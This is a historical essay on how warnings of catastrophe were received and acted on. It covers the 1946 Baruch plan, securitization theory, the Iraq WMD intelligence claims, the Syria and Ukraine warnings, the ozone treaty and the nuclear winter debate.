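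The United States might have made trust easier with a sacrifice that signaled good faith, such as halting production. Instead it exploded two bombs at Bikini atoll in July, during the talks. In September Stalin told a journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. He may not have believed this, since he was spending heavily to build one, but he had reason to distrust a warning about the bomb from the only country that owned any.

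Baruch insisted on a vote before the end of the year. On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote did not settle the matter, because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union.

### Explanations that do not depend on fear

Although Baruch usually gets some of the blame for the Soviet refusal, dropping the clause on the veto would probably have made it more polite but not prevented it. Gromyko objected to international ownership and to letting the Americans keep their bombs until late in the process, and both were already in the Acheson-Lilienthal plan.

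The talks may never have had a chance. According to *Not just Oppenheimer* (von Hippel, 2024), Stalin started a bomb programme in 1943 and gave it top priority after Hiroshima. If he was determined to have a bomb, no American draft would have satisfied him. TIME's *Heads Up*, published soon after the war, described American public opinion as "stridently against" any real surrender of the lead in bomb production. The two governments were also quarrelling over Iran and eastern Europe, and in February 1946 the public learned that Soviet spies in Canada had sought atomic secrets.

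The political scientist Florian Rabitz argues more generally that new technologies are especially hard to regulate between states because nobody knows what they will lead to and only some states have them. Both obstacles shrink with time, but by then countries have built their industries and armed forces around the technology. In 1946 the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union was certain it needed one. Several of these causes would each have been enough to stop an agreement, and even an audience that fully believed the scientists might not have been able to reach one. The failure is therefore weak evidence against the scientists' method.

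### From fear of the bomb to fear of the Russians

A more serious charge is that the campaign made matters worse, and Rabinowitch came to believe this himself. By January 1951, the Soviet Union had the bomb, Truman had approved work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, and some Americans were calling for atomic attacks in Korea. In an editorial that month in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Rabinowitch wrote that the scientists had left the public "half-educated". People had learned how terrible the bomb was but not that negotiation was the best way out. In trying to frighten people into being rational, he wrote, the scientists had "frightened many into abject fear or blind hatred".

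Boyer agrees and thinks the campaign's main effect was probably to increase support for stockpiling. Polls show the mood he has in mind. In August 1950, 28 per cent of Americans favoured using the bomb in Korea, and about a year later just over half favoured using it there on "military targets". By then NSC-68 had given officials a similar argument for building more weapons.

The scientists told Americans that the bomb was terrible and that other countries would soon have it. The same warning would lead people who trusted the Soviet Union to favor international control and people who distrusted it to favor building more American bombs. The Cold War moved people from the first group to the second.

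Boyer cannot show how much the campaign itself contributed. Americans already wanted to keep their lead before most of the frightening articles appeared, and Boyer notes that Hiroshima itself had terrified them. He also gives weight to Soviet policy and to anti-Communist feeling at home. The scientists lost influence for other reasons as well. Many were exhausted and had gone back to research by 1947, and *Containing science*, a dissertation on the Cold War, describes how the government worked to undermine the credibility of scientists who opposed nuclear weapons.

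Fear of the bomb did contribute to a later agreement. In the 1950s scientists warned that nuclear tests were spreading radioactive strontium through pastures and milk. Boyer considers public alarm crucial to the treaty of 1963, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up testing above ground. The treaty required much less than Baruch had proposed. The parties kept their weapons and could keep testing them underground, and each could detect atmospheric explosions from outside the others' borders.

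### Protecting humanity or protecting the nation

In the 1990s Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and their colleagues, later known as the Copenhagen School, developed the theory of securitization, which offers terms for the change from one fear to the other. In this theory, a speaker claims that something threatens the survival of something people value, usually the state, and calls for measures that normal politics would not allow. If the audience accepts the claim, the issue becomes a matter of security. When what is to be protected is humanity or another group larger than a state, Buzan and Wæver call the process macrosecuritization.

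The theory is about whether people accept a warning, not whether it is true. Accurate and inflated warnings can each succeed or fail.

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, asked why the great powers so rarely accept warnings on behalf of humanity. In his dissertation, whose abstract is reprinted on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he distinguished the view that humanity is in danger and states must act together from the view that a rival endangers the nation. He argued that the great powers take extraordinary action only when the first view prevails among all of them, which doesn't happen when they fear each other more than the common danger. Sears expected the outcome to depend on how stable the balance of power is, how strong the advocates of each view are at home, and what leaders believe. He compared the atomic talks of 1942 to 1946 with the Biological Weapons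 Convention, negotiated from 1968 to 1972, and with AI since 2014.

The atomic case fits all three conditions. The war had overturned the balance of power, and the scientists had far less influence in Washington than the armed forces and Congress. Truman believed both stories. On 25 July 1945 he wrote in his diary that the bomb might be the destruction by fire foretold in the Bible. Six days later he told his wife that he had "an ace in the hole" in dealing with Stalin.

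Three cases are too few to show which of the conditions matters, especially when the only success is doubtful. In the tribute *Nathan Sears*, existential risk researcher Haydn Belfield (2023) asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count, since the Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. A simpler explanation for the convention is that restraint was easy because, as in the race with no lead at stake, getting ahead was worth little. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, having decided that they were of little military use.

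Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, warned that treating a danger to humanity as a matter of national security could make the danger worse. Critics have since raised the same objection to Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for beating China to superintelligence.

Sears assumed that the bomb was a threat to humanity and that governments failed to treat it as one. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the European Journal of International Relations that builds on his work, points out that people in the 1940s disagreed about whether the bomb was such a threat. The scientists were convinced, Truman was half convinced, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. There was some reason for doubt, since the world had only about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, all of them American. By the time the danger was obvious, governments had built alliances and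 strategies around nuclear weapons and found the weapons very hard to give up.

The article adds that many people think nuclear weapons make major wars rarer but would make such a war far worse. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, a president who serves eight years faces a risk of about 8 per cent and enjoys the peace in the meantime. Over a century the risk is 63 per cent, but most of it falls on other people. Each government can therefore have sensible reasons, from its own point of view, to leave the problem to the next. The article suggests that the same could happen with climate engineering and possibly with AI. This argument is better at explaining why nuclear weapons have lasted than at explaining the events of 1946, when a president could not yet point to a long nuclear peace.

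The same is true of Lewis-Jones's explanation that nuclear weapons have become part of how the states that own them see themselves. That may be why those states don't disarm now, but it doesn't apply to the Soviet Union in 1946, which had no nuclear weapons yet.

*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) argues that the cause lies in how states think about time. Modern states assume that they will go on indefinitely, so a warning that humanity may soon end challenges the system of states as well as its weapons. Policymakers respond by "eternalizing" the danger, treating it as something the world can live with forever. The paper finds this response in the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992. It also fits the fate of *One World or None*, which asked governments to give up some of their sovereignty, but they adopted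 a policy of living with the bomb instead. However, states assumed their own permanence throughout the period, so the idea cannot easily explain why they agreed to some limits on weapons and not others.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, are less sure than these writers that the failure to protect humanity is a loss. Somebody has to decide what counts as a danger to humanity and what emergency measures it justifies, and they fear that a powerful state will do so and present its own interests as everyone's. They were writing about Sears's proposals, but Soviet diplomats had made much the same objection to Baruch's. The authority he wanted would have owned uranium mines inside the Soviet Union and could have called for punishment that Moscow had no power to veto. In the vote of December 1946, ten members sided with the United States and only Poland with the Soviet Union, which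 gave some idea of how such a body might divide.

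## The Iraq war and the cost of claims found to be false

In 2003 the United States again asked members of the United Nations to act together against a nuclear danger, this time from a single country, Iraq. On 5 February Colin Powell, the secretary of state, told the Security Council that Saddam Hussein was still trying to build a nuclear bomb and was hiding chemical and biological weapons. Six weeks later American and British forces invaded. They found no nuclear programme and no stockpiles of the other weapons. Official inquiries have since published much of the intelligence behind the warning, including doubts the public had not heard at the time.

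### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a high-strength aluminium alloy. The CIA concluded they were for centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it very fast. The Department of Energy, which employs the government's nuclear experts, thought they were more likely for artillery rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

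A commission appointed by President George W. Bush described the dispute over the tubes in *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of its 2005 report. The CIA was more confident in its view because the Army's experts on conventional weapons thought the tubes were a poor choice for rockets. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, CIA analysts called this a cover story, so even evidence against their theory seemed to support it. Everyone agreed that Iraq could have used the tubes in centrifuges, and the CIA stressed this when it told senior officials about the dispute.

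On 8 September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said on television that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". The agencies had agreed only that the tubes could be used that way.

In a National Intelligence Estimate that October, most of the agencies judged with "moderate confidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade, though not before 2007. The State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, disagreed. The Energy Department rejected the argument about the tubes but accepted the conclusion for other reasons, such as Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines. The administration released part of the estimate shortly before Congress voted on war but, by Kaufmann's count, kept forty caveats and dissents secret until July 2003.

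Powell told the Security Council that experts disagreed about the tubes. But he said most American experts thought they were for centrifuges, and he did not say that the doubters included the Energy Department and his own department's analysts. In 2004 the Senate's intelligence committee concluded that the information available before the war had indicated that the tubes were for rockets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*.

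### Uranium from Niger

The other nuclear claim began with reports from a foreign intelligence service that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq up to 500 tons of yellowcake, a uranium concentrate. Even if the reports were true, the purchase would not have brought Iraq close to a bomb, because Iraq already had about 550 tons of uranium under international seal and had no working plant to enrich it.

In February 2002 the CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger to look into a reported deal to sell uranium to Iraq. He came back believing there was "nothing to the story". But he also reported that a former prime minister had met an Iraqi delegation in 1999 and assumed it wanted uranium. The State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, thought the trip supported its doubts about the deal, while CIA analysts thought it added little. The CIA did not brief Vice President Dick Cheney on Wilson's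 findings, although Cheney had asked about the deal.

The table follows the claim through the documents in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004).

| Date and document | The claim | The doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2002, the classified estimate | Iraq is "vigorously trying" to obtain uranium | INR calls this "highly dubious", but an editing mistake puts its note about 60 pages away, with the tubes |
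| 4 to 6 October, drafts of a speech by Bush | Iraq "has been caught" trying to buy uranium | The CIA objects, its director telephones the White House, and the line comes out |
| 19 December, State Department fact sheet | Iraq has failed to declare its "efforts to procure uranium from Niger" | INR asks for the word "reported", but its message arrives too late |
| 28 January 2003, Bush's State of the Union address | The British government "has learned" that Iraq sought uranium in Africa | No intelligence official asks the White House to remove the line |
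| 5 February, Powell's speech | None | Officials ask a CIA analyst about the uranium and leave it out |

The safeguards worked in October and February but failed before the January address, when a CIA official and a White House official discussed the line by telephone. Both told the Senate committee that they had talked about protecting secret sources, not about whether the claim was true. They chose to cite Britain because it had already published the claim, even though the CIA had told Congress in October that the British were exaggerating.

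The evidence that discredited the story was already in Washington. In October an Italian journalist had given the American embassy in Rome copies of documents about the supposed sale. An INR analyst grew suspicious because a companion document with the same stamp described a joint military campaign by several countries, including Iraq and Iran, which were old enemies. A CIA office filed its copy without passing it on, and the agency's Iraq analysts did not get theirs until mid-January. On 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) announced that the documents were fakes.

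This record contradicts part of Kaufmann's account. Kaufmann says the CIA told the White House in early 2002 that the uranium story was not credible and the documents were forgeries, but the United States did not have the documents yet. In September 2002 the CIA approved two passages about the uranium for Bush to use, and in January 2003 its nuclear analysts still believed that Iraq was probably looking for uranium in Africa. Kaufmann also says that CIA analysts had rejected the nuclear explanation for the tubes, when the agency was its main supporter. Officials did inflate the threat, but the CIA helped them more than Kaufmann acknowledges.

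### Mistaken belief and deliberate overstatement

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a mainly American team of weapons specialists, searched the country. It concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had gradually lost the ability to restart it, though Saddam remained interested in doing so once sanctions ended. It also concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes. Powell had thought it odd that Iraq wanted such precisely made tubes for rockets. The Survey Group attributed the precision to engineers under a demanding boss, who had tightened the specifications to try to make the rockets more accurate without taking time to find out why they missed.

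After the 1991 Gulf War, the analysts had discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was far larger than they had thought, and they were afraid of missing another one. The presidential commission considered their suspicion of Iraq reasonable but said that it had become a presumption, to the point that they wanted proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. Nearly all their information on mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Some intelligence officials had serious doubts about Curveball before Powell's speech, but nobody told Powell about them.

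The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. Kaufmann cites numerous complaints of such pressure, many of them anonymous, from serving and retired officials. Neither kind of testimony is fully reliable, because analysts had little reason to admit to an official inquiry that they had given in to pressure, and after the war they had good reason to blame politicians when talking to reporters.

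Even if every analyst was sincere, officials could have overstated what the analysts told them. The commission had no authority to investigate this, but the Senate committee did so in a report completed in 2008. It judged officials' speeches by the intelligence written before the war, not by later discoveries, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*. The committee found that statements about a nuclear programme generally matched the agencies' estimates but left out their disagreements. It was much harsher about claims that Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners, which the intelligence did not support. The committee's Democratic chairman, Jay Rockefeller, said that the administration had presented as fact intelligence that was "unsubstantiated, contradicted, or even non-existent", according to FAS's *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq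 Intel*. Most of the committee's Republicans opposed the report.

Some of the most effective warnings made no factual claim that anyone could test. Robin (2013), in *Bush Did Not Simply Lie in the Run-up to the Iraq War*, points to the administration's line that it did not want the "smoking gun" to be a mushroom cloud. When a journalist later asked Bush about the difference between having weapons and possibly acquiring them, he replied, "So what's the difference?" This argument leaves sceptics to prove that disaster cannot happen. Robin is right that many of Bush's sentences made no testable claim, but Cheney said flatly that Iraq had "reconstituted its nuclear weapons program". A few weeks later, the intelligence agencies made the same judgment with only moderate confidence.

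A British inquiry led by Sir John Chilcot, which reported in 2016, similarly distinguished error from overstatement. Tony Blair, the prime minister, had written in the foreword to a September 2002 government dossier that intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam was still producing chemical and biological weapons. Chilcot found that the intelligence had not established this, and that the government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty. He found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the text of the dossier, but said the intelligence chiefs should have told Blair that his foreword claimed more than the intelligence supported.

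### Why the debate did not stop the claims

Many people pointed out before the war that the evidence was weak. Kaufmann gives five reasons why this made so little difference.

First, the administration changed the question. For years the debate was whether the United States could stop Saddam from attacking his neighbours, and most experts thought it could. In 2002 officials began asking whether Americans could risk waiting for him to attack the United States. Suppose that 60 of 100 legislators think Saddam can be contained in the Middle East and 40 want to overthrow him. If 25 of the 60 are unwilling to risk an attack on an American city, there are now 65 votes for war, even though nobody has changed their mind about whether he can be contained in the Middle East.

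The White House also controlled which intelligence the public saw, and people tended to trust a president on national security. The press, independent experts and the opposition party were too weak or divided to correct its claims. In two weeks of evening television news early in 2003, more than half of the 393 people quoted about Iraq were American officials, and only 4 per cent were Americans who expressed doubts. Finally, the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made people more willing to believe in new threats.

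The political scientist Ronald Krebs replied to Kaufmann in an exchange of letters, *Selling the Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann, 2005). Krebs thought the attacks explained far more than the powers of the presidency did. Frightened people ask what is possible rather than what is probable, so it did not help to show that an Iraqi attack was unlikely. In his view, most Democrats who kept quiet were unconvinced but had no argument that the public would accept. Daniel Nexon, in *Was effective opposition to the Iraq War impossible?* (Duck of Minerva, 2005), agreed with much of this but thought it risked circular reasoning. The opposition's failure does not prove that it was bound to fail, since better arguments or organisation might have worked.

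Jane Cramer rejects both explanations in *Militarized Patriotism* (2007). She blames pressure to be patriotic and habits, formed during the Cold War, of deferring to the president on war. She argues that the debate was effectively over when Congress authorised force in October 2002, after which anyone who had voted for the war had to defend that vote or stay silent.

The polls that Kaufmann collected partly support both him and Krebs. Support for invading Iraq reached 74 per cent in November 2001, when the attacks were fresh and the campaign for war had not begun. It had dropped to about 50 per cent by August 2002, then rose to 66 per cent by March 2003 as officials made their case. Fading memories of the attacks can't explain that rise. But the vote in Congress fits poorly with the accounts of Krebs and Cramer, because fear and patriotism did not stop 133 representatives, including most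 House Democrats, and 23 senators from voting no. Britain had neither a president nor an attack on the scale of 11 September, yet the House of Commons approved the war by 412 votes to 149. The British government did control what the public saw of the intelligence, as Kaufmann's theory requires, though many MPs also voted out of loyalty to their party or to the American alliance.

### Who joined and who refused

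The claims were most successful in the United States. Congress authorised force by 296 to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate, and many members gave the nuclear threat as a main reason. More than 130 members had attended hearings that summer and autumn, and none had questioned what officials told them about the threat.

Britain sent about 46,000 troops, Australia about 2,000 and Poland a small force. The White House listed more than 40 other supporters, most of which took no part in the invasion. Blair needed the public claims to persuade Parliament, but they were not what won him over. Chilcot published a private note from July 2002, two months before the dossier, in which Blair promised Bush, "I will be with you, whatever."

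In November 2002 all fifteen members of the Security Council voted for Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a final chance to disarm and sent inspectors back. The United States, Britain and Spain then sought a second resolution to clear the way for war. They abandoned the attempt on 17 March 2003, after failing to find the nine votes they needed and after France threatened a veto.

Some of the other governments also thought that Iraq might be dangerous. In the same month as Resolution 1441, a French official told the Americans that France believed Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. France and the United States disagreed mostly about what to do. By March the inspectors were also giving the Council a way to check the claims on the ground, which American voters had lacked in October. The IAEA had visited 141 sites and found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, and Hans Blix, who led the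 search for other weapons, said that disarmament would take months. The shared belief that Iraq might be dangerous had been enough to secure agreement on inspections, but getting governments to agree to war became harder when the inspectors found nothing.

### Trust at home

Americans' belief in the claims took years to fade. Early in 2004, after months of searching had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, 57 per cent still thought the country had possessed them before the war. Trust in Bush fell sooner. In July 2003, half of those polled said they would be less likely to believe such claims from him again, while 45 per cent said it would make no difference. The share who told Gallup that the administration had deliberately misled the public rose from 31 per cent in mid-2003 to 53 per cent in early 2008.

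The false claims probably did not cause all of that loss. Over the same years, thousands of Americans died in an occupation that officials had expected to be short and cheap. Kaufmann thought casualties explained the early fall in Bush's approval better than the missing weapons did, because most people still believed the weapons existed.

### The Syria vote of August 2013

On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. David Cameron, the British prime minister, wanted to join American strikes on the Syrian government. His intelligence chiefs wrote in a published letter that it was "highly likely" that the Syrian government was responsible. Cameron told the Commons that there was no complete certainty and that MPs had to make a judgment. He also said Iraq had "well and truly poisoned" the well of public opinion. On 29 August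 the Commons rejected his motion by 285 votes to 272.

Cameron would have won the Syria vote if seven of the MPs who opposed him had switched sides, so anything that influenced seven MPs can be called decisive. Iraq very likely did, since many speakers brought it up and the Labour opposition demanded "compelling evidence" before any strike. Other factors probably did too. Cameron had recalled Parliament in a hurry, before United Nations inspectors had reported. Thirty of his own party's MPs voted against him, and many members doubted that a few days of missile strikes would help anyone in Syria. The chaos in Libya after the 2011 intervention was also a more recent reason for caution than Iraq.

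Whatever effect the Iraq war had, MPs were still willing to use force in September 2014, when they approved air strikes on the Islamic State group in Iraq by 524 to 43. The Iraqi government had asked for help, and the group had publicised its own killings, so MPs had little need to rely on secret intelligence.

### The warnings about Ukraine

From the autumn of 2021, American officials told their allies that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. Britain and several eastern European governments took the warnings seriously, but the French and German governments doubted that Vladimir Putin would order a full invasion. In January 2022 Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president, asked western leaders not to spread panic. Russia invaded on 24 February.

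On 3 February a State Department spokesman said that Russia planned to film a fake attack as a pretext for war, but offered no proof. Matt Lee of the Associated Press replied that he remembered the weapons of mass destruction in Iraq and the assurances that Kabul would not fall, which had proved false six months earlier. Two weeks later Antony Blinken, who held Powell's old post as secretary of state, acknowledged the comparison with Iraq in the Security Council and said that he had come to prevent a war, not to start one.

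Still, Iraq does not explain well who believed the warnings. Britain had been as wrong as the United States in 2003, yet its government agreed with Washington in 2022. The two countries share far more raw intelligence with each other than either does with France or Germany. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* that French intelligence had expected an invasion to bring Russia such heavy losses that it would choose something else. French analysts could have made this mistake about Putin without any memory of Powell. Zelensky had his own reason for calm, since talk of war was hurting the Ukrainian economy. Distrust left over from Iraq may have made these doubts easier to hold, but there is little sign that it caused them.

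American and British officials responded to the scepticism by publishing intelligence they would normally have kept secret. They wanted to convince allies and expose any Russian pretext before Moscow could use it. In early December they let the press see an estimate that Russia was planning to use up to 175,000 troops, along with satellite photographs. Private companies sold similar pictures, and Russians posted videos of tanks on trains, so anyone could check that the army was gathering. The warnings about staged pretexts could also be checked. On 18 February separatist leaders in eastern Ukraine announced an emergency evacuation, but the metadata in their video files showed they had recorded the announcements two days earlier.

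Powell had also shown the Security Council photographs and played recordings, but his audience had to accept his interpretation of what was inside a truck or a building. In 2022, outsiders could count the tanks for themselves. The United States was also asking for less in 2022, so listeners who suspected its motives had less to fear from believing its claims. Powell's evidence was part of a case for war, whereas President Biden had ruled out sending troops to fight in Ukraine and wanted allies to prepare sanctions.

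However, the French and Germans doubted that Putin had decided to invade, and photographs could not show what he had decided. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, Bruno Kahl, was in Kyiv for talks on the morning of the invasion and had to leave by road.

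## Ozone loss, nuclear winter, swine flu and the year 2000 bug

The warnings about Iraq and Ukraine were accusations against governments, while four other well-known warnings concerned dangers that would have harmed people on every side. Scientists warned in 1974 that the ozone layer would thin, and in 1983 that a nuclear war would freeze the survivors. In the 1990s computer specialists warned that machines everywhere might fail when the date changed to 2000, and in 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an influenza pandemic. In each case, governments were asked to act before anyone could be sure of the harm, but some of the warnings were much easier to check than others.

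| Warning | Main claim | What the warners wanted | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss, from 1974 | Gases from spray cans and refrigerators destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light | An end to the gases | Measure the ozone |
| Nuclear winter, from 1983 | Smoke from burning cities would darken and freeze much of the world | Far smaller nuclear arsenals | Use models and study smaller fires |
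| Year 2000 bug, from the 1990s | Many computers will misread the year and fail | Repairs before 1 January 2000 | Set a computer's clock forward, or wait |
| Swine flu, 2009 | A new virus is spreading worldwide and could kill many people | Vaccines, drugs and reports of cases | Estimate the deaths, months or years later |

### Ozone forecasts and the Antarctic hole

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, published a paper about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom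 can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules this way. Less ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, which causes more skin cancer. In 1974 all this was a prediction from chemistry, and nobody had yet measured any ozone loss.

The US National Academy of Sciences estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if it kept releasing CFCs. Its estimate changed as chemists measured the reactions better, from about 7 per cent in 1976 to 16.5 per cent in 1979, 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. Judged by the 1984 estimate, the 1979 figure was at least four times too high, but it was not inflated, because it matched the evidence available in 1979.

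In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than 30 per cent in the Antarctic spring. A NASA satellite had recorded the same loss, but its software had flagged the readings as probable errors. No model had predicted such a loss, because the modellers had left out reactions that occur on ice clouds in the polar stratosphere. Scientists had badly underestimated the danger over Antarctica, after eleven years of argument over whether they were exaggerating it.

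### Why governments signed the Montreal Protocol

On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community agreed in Montreal to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The negotiators had deliberately set aside the Antarctic ozone hole because nobody had proved what caused it. American scientists were flying instruments through the hole that month, and two weeks after the signing they announced that chlorine was very probably to blame.

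The evidence mattered more in the later decisions to end CFC production. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was also thinning over the Northern Hemisphere. Within days DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said it would stop making them. It had promised in 1975 to do so if scientists proved that CFCs endangered health. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 the richer countries brought their deadline forward to 1996.

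Substitutes for CFCs made agreement easier, although most did not exist yet. Other gases or a hand pump could easily replace CFCs in spray cans, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Replacing them in refrigerators was harder. DuPont cut back its search for alternatives around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, saying it could supply substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. That year the American industry accepted the idea of international limits, partly because it feared Congress would otherwise restrict American firms alone.

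The payoffs were also unusually favourable. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol's cuts would cost the country about $21 billion. It put the benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths, at about $3.6 trillion if other countries joined in and $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone. Even if the agency had exaggerated the benefits fiftyfold, the United States would have gained by cutting alone. This resembles the racing example with D above 30, where each country does best by holding back regardless of what the other does.

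The protocol used trade restrictions to draw in countries with less to gain. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later stopped buying products that contained them. This countered the temptation to free ride, because each new member shrank the market open to countries that stayed out. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund that paid their added costs. China and India joined soon after the fund was agreed.

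Public alarm about ozone loss helped most at the beginning. Fear of skin cancer cut American sales of spray cans before any ban, and "hole" was a more frightening word than "depletion". In 1987 newspapers reported that the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, favoured hats and sunglasses over a treaty, and the ridicule weakened opponents of controls in Washington. But the British and French public were much calmer, and their governments signed the treaty too. Fear gave some governments a reason to start negotiating, but the costs, substitutes and trade rules better explain why nearly all governments eventually joined.

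Some later alarms about ozone were false. In February 1992 NASA announced record levels of ozone-destroying chlorine over New England and Canada, and said that a hole might open over the north that winter. The weather warmed and no hole appeared. Journalists also reported that ultraviolet light was blinding sheep in southern Chile, but investigators found an eye infection. Critics emphasized both stories, but this did little lasting damage to ozone science, perhaps because the Antarctic hole came back every year and could be measured.

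Countries have since phased out nearly 99 per cent of the banned substances, according to UNEP's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Layer Depletion 2022* (2022). Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025) reported from American government data that the 2025 Antarctic hole was the fifth smallest since 1992. Every country has ratified the protocol, and WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level if policies do not change. The 2022 assessment projected that this would happen around 2040 for most of the world and 2066 for Antarctica. The treaty still exempts chemicals that factories use to make other chemicals. Negotiators had assumed that only 0.5 per cent of these would escape into the air, but the leaks are slowing the recovery, according to Reimann, Western and colleagues'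 *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026).

The preparedness paradox has hardly affected the ozone warning's reputation. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so the hole still opens each spring, and people can watch the gases decline and the ozone slowly return. When emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012, monitoring stations detected the increase, scientists traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell again. Researchers have also simulated a world without the Montreal Protocol, in which about two-thirds of the ozone would be gone by 2065. Molina and Rowland shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Paul Crutzen, who also studied ozone.

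### Nuclear winter and its revision

Crutzen also helped start the debate about nuclear winter. In 1982 he and John Birks calculated that smoke from forests and cities burning in a nuclear war could block most sunlight for weeks. Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues developed the idea in the journal *Science* in December 1983. For a war of 5,000 megatons, less than half of what the two superpowers possessed, they estimated that temperatures inland would fall to between −15 and −25°C. They acknowledged that their model followed a single column of air, without winds, oceans or seasons, and said that the oceans would keep coasts warmer. In the same issue Paul Ehrlich, Sagan and 18 other scientists wrote that they could not rule out human extinction.

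Sagan, already famous as a television presenter, described the results nearly two months before the paper appeared, in *Parade*, a magazine that came with millions of Sunday newspapers, and at a conference in Washington that Soviet scientists joined by satellite. In *Foreign Affairs* he suggested that a war using between 500 and 2,000 warheads might cause the catastrophe. The United States and the Soviet Union had more than 50,000 between them, and he urged both to cut their arsenals below that threshold.

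The prospect of nuclear winter gave each superpower a selfish reason for restraint. If smoke from burning Soviet cities would cause famine in America, a successful first strike would ruin the attacker even if nobody fired back. But governments could still choose their own remedy, as they could after the atomic scientists' warnings. In March 1985 Caspar Weinberger, the US defence secretary, told Congress that nuclear winter was possible and that this strengthened the case for deterrence and for a missile shield.

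Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev both took notice of the nuclear winter models. In a 1985 interview Reagan compared the effects of a nuclear war to snow that fell in July after a great volcanic eruption. Gorbachev said in 2000 that the models had been "a great stimulus" to act. He signed a treaty in 1987 to destroy intermediate-range missiles and another in 1991 to reduce long-range weapons. But the treaties may have had other causes. The Soviet economy was failing, the Chernobyl accident of 1986 had shown what radiation could do, and Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons long before 1983. The treaties also left both arsenals far above Sagan's threshold, so the leaders evidently did not treat it as a limit.

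In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, the climate scientist whose remarks on honesty later caused controversy, revised the nuclear winter forecast. Their three-dimensional model included heat from the oceans and rain that washed out smoke. Summer temperatures in the middle latitudes fell by roughly 12°C, well under half the inland drop in the 1983 study, and recovered sooner. In *Foreign Affairs* they called the probability of the global apocalypse "vanishingly low" and suggested "nuclear fall" as a better name. They still thought that failed harvests could kill more people than the explosions, including in countries far from the war, but many newspaper readers remembered only that the theory had collapsed.

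### Kuwait's oil fires and later models

In January 1991, as war with Iraq began, Sagan and Turco warned about a smaller version of the same process. They said that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, smoke might rise high enough to spread across southern Asia and damage its harvests. Retreating Iraqi troops lit more than 600 wells. The smoke made it dark at noon and cooled the Gulf by several degrees, but most of it stayed below about six kilometres, where rain soon removes soot. Asia's harvests were unharmed. Sagan listed the forecast among his mistakes in a 1995 book.

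The Kuwait oil fires were a poor test of nuclear winter, because hundreds of separate wells do not burn like a city, where fires can merge and drive smoke much higher. But Sagan had linked the fires to nuclear winter before they began. If harvests had failed, supporters of the theory would surely have counted that in its favor, so critics had some right to count the actual result against it.

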